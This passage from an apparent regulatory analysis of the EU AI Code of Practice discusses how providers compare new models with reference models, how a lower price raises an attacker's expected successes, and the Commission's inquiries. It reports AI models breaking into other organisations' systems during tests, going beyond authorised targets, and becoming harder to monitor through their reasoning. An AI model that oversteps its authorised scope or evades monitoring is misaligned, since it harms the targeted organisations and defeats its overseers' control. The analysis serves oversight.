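Describing Sol as "close to Astra" isn't enough for the comparison, because Sol could score five points lower than Astra on average and still score five points higher on a virology test.

Sol's lower price also matters. Suppose an attacker has €10,000, and each attempt to break into a company costs €10 with Astra and €2 with Sol. Astra succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and Sol once in 2,000, and the attempts are independent.

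| | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the attacker can afford | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expected successes | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chance of at least one success | 63% | 92% |

Sol is half as good at the task but more dangerous for the same money. A benchmark that gives each model one attempt per task would wrongly rank Sol as the less dangerous model for this attacker. OpenAI should therefore compare the two models at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts. The Code doesn't expressly require this, but a large fall in price is a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. The lower price matters less where laboratory work or the number of targets limits the attacker, and monitoring may catch somebody who makes 5,000 attempts.

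OpenAI would also need new evidence about how GPT-6.1 Sol behaves. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was far more likely than Astra to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6.1 Sol may behave much better, but OpenAI can't establish that from the model's capability scores.

OpenAI may have an easier way to avoid some repeat work than passing Appendix 2.2. If Sol and Astra came from the same large pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as one model, and OpenAI could argue that Measure 1.2 let it reuse the parts of Astra's assessment that were still appropriate. This argument is reasonable for a minor update but weak for a version with a new price, new training and different behaviour, since those changes are likely to make parts of the old assessment inappropriate. If Sol had its own pre-training run, the argument would fail.

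### What the Commission has asked

The Commission first used its enforcement powers on 29 August 2026, less than a month after they took effect. On that day the AI Office sent formal requests for information to providers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. (Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.)

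The Code's relief matters most for outside evaluation and monitoring. A provider that had skipped an outside evaluation because its model was similarly safe would probably have had to explain this in its answers to the Commission. The Commission hasn't published the questions or the answers, so it's impossible to tell whether any provider skipped one for this reason.

The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, with help from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. By late November, the Commission had sent the two companies further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the questions covered the number of incidents,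 where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their practices.

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which matters when a new model is compared with an older one. Suppose a company accepted the older model partly because staff could read its reasoning and stop it when it planned something harmful. The new model scores lower on every risk test, but its written reasoning is a poor guide to what it will do. The loss of a safeguard is a known difference, so the new model should normally fail the comparison for loss of control. OpenAI's own tiers support this, since a model's ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning helps put it in the second tier for that risk.

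Officials can expose some bad comparisons through a request for information. They can ask for the exact versions of both models, the test software, the computing budgets and the size of the safety margin. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. But the AI Office would probably have to evaluate the model itself under Article 92 to find out whether the testers had failed to draw out both models' abilities. If the reference model belonged to a rival, officials would need suitable access to that model too.

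Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that also concerns this practical problem. The Future Society and other organisations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. Similarity claims need verification more than most, because the provider uses its own results to justify fewer outside evaluations.

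The Commission has also begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers how a company divides responsibility for risk. It distinguishes those who own a risk from those who oversee it, those who support and monitor its management, and those who provide assurance. This division is well suited to similarity claims. The team that wants to release the model could prepare the comparison, and assurance staff with no stake in the release date could try to disprove it.

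The report interprets the Code by its ordinary wording, surrounding text and purpose, and also considers proportionality. The same method would help with the open questions in Appendix 2, such as whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become the next reference model. A provider would probably rely on proportionality to argue that such a model can.

### When an incident costs a model its reference status

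In late July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public, The Indian Express reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen later also cited loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

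A model can't be a safe reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Whether an intrusion provides those grounds depends largely on why the provider accepted the model. If the provider believed the model couldn't break into a defended network, that reason no longer holds after a successful break-in. If the provider knew the model could break in but believed it would stay within its instructions, an unauthorised attack undermines that reason just as much. The provider has a better defence if a tester mistakenly gave the model a real company's address and told it the company was part of the exercise. Even then, the provider should ask why the model didn't notice the mistake or stop.

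If the attack came from a test version without safeguards, and the released version has controls that would have prevented it, the released version might keep its status. The provider would have to show that those controls work against the model's own actions, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests from users would not stop a model that starts an attack while working on a harmless request.

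One incident may also be consistent with the earlier evidence. Suppose a provider saw no unauthorised attacks in 300 test runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. If it then sees one attack in the next 1,000 runs, that rate of 0.1% is well within the range it should have expected, and the incident does not show that the tests were wrong. But the provider would have to reconsider accepting the model if it had taken zero observed attacks to mean zero risk.

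OpenAI's framework gives a serious incident as an example of when OpenAI might reassess a model and update its Model Report. This threshold is lower than the one for losing reference status. An incident can undermine the reasons for accepting a model before anyone knows whether its risks are unacceptable. The Code doesn't clearly stop the provider from using the model as a reference for a new release during that period, but the provider should wait until the risks are known. Existing models that rely on a disqualified reference already have a six-month grace period, and there is little reason to add another while the reference is under investigation.

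The Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models still under test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. The dispute could decide whether a provider broke the law, but it matters much less for reference status, because a model's behavior in a test is evidence about the model whether or not the Act applied at the time.

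The same goes for a model that never reaches the market. It can't normally be a reference under the date rule, but its behaviour may cast doubt on a released model with similar training. The provider shouldn't assume that the fault is unique to the version that caused the incident, particularly before it knows the cause.

An intrusion is much weaker evidence about other risks. A model that attacks a company's network may still be a sound reference model for biological weapons risk if its provider has good evidence that the model gives no useful help with such weapons. However, the literal wording of Appendix 2.1 could rule the model out.

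The Code has no procedure for restoring a model's status as a reference once it is lost. A provider could add safeguards, put the new version through the full process and send the AI Office an updated report. The new version should then be able to serve as a reference, but the old one would remain disqualified. To rely on the new version, a later model would have to match its safeguards as well as its test scores.
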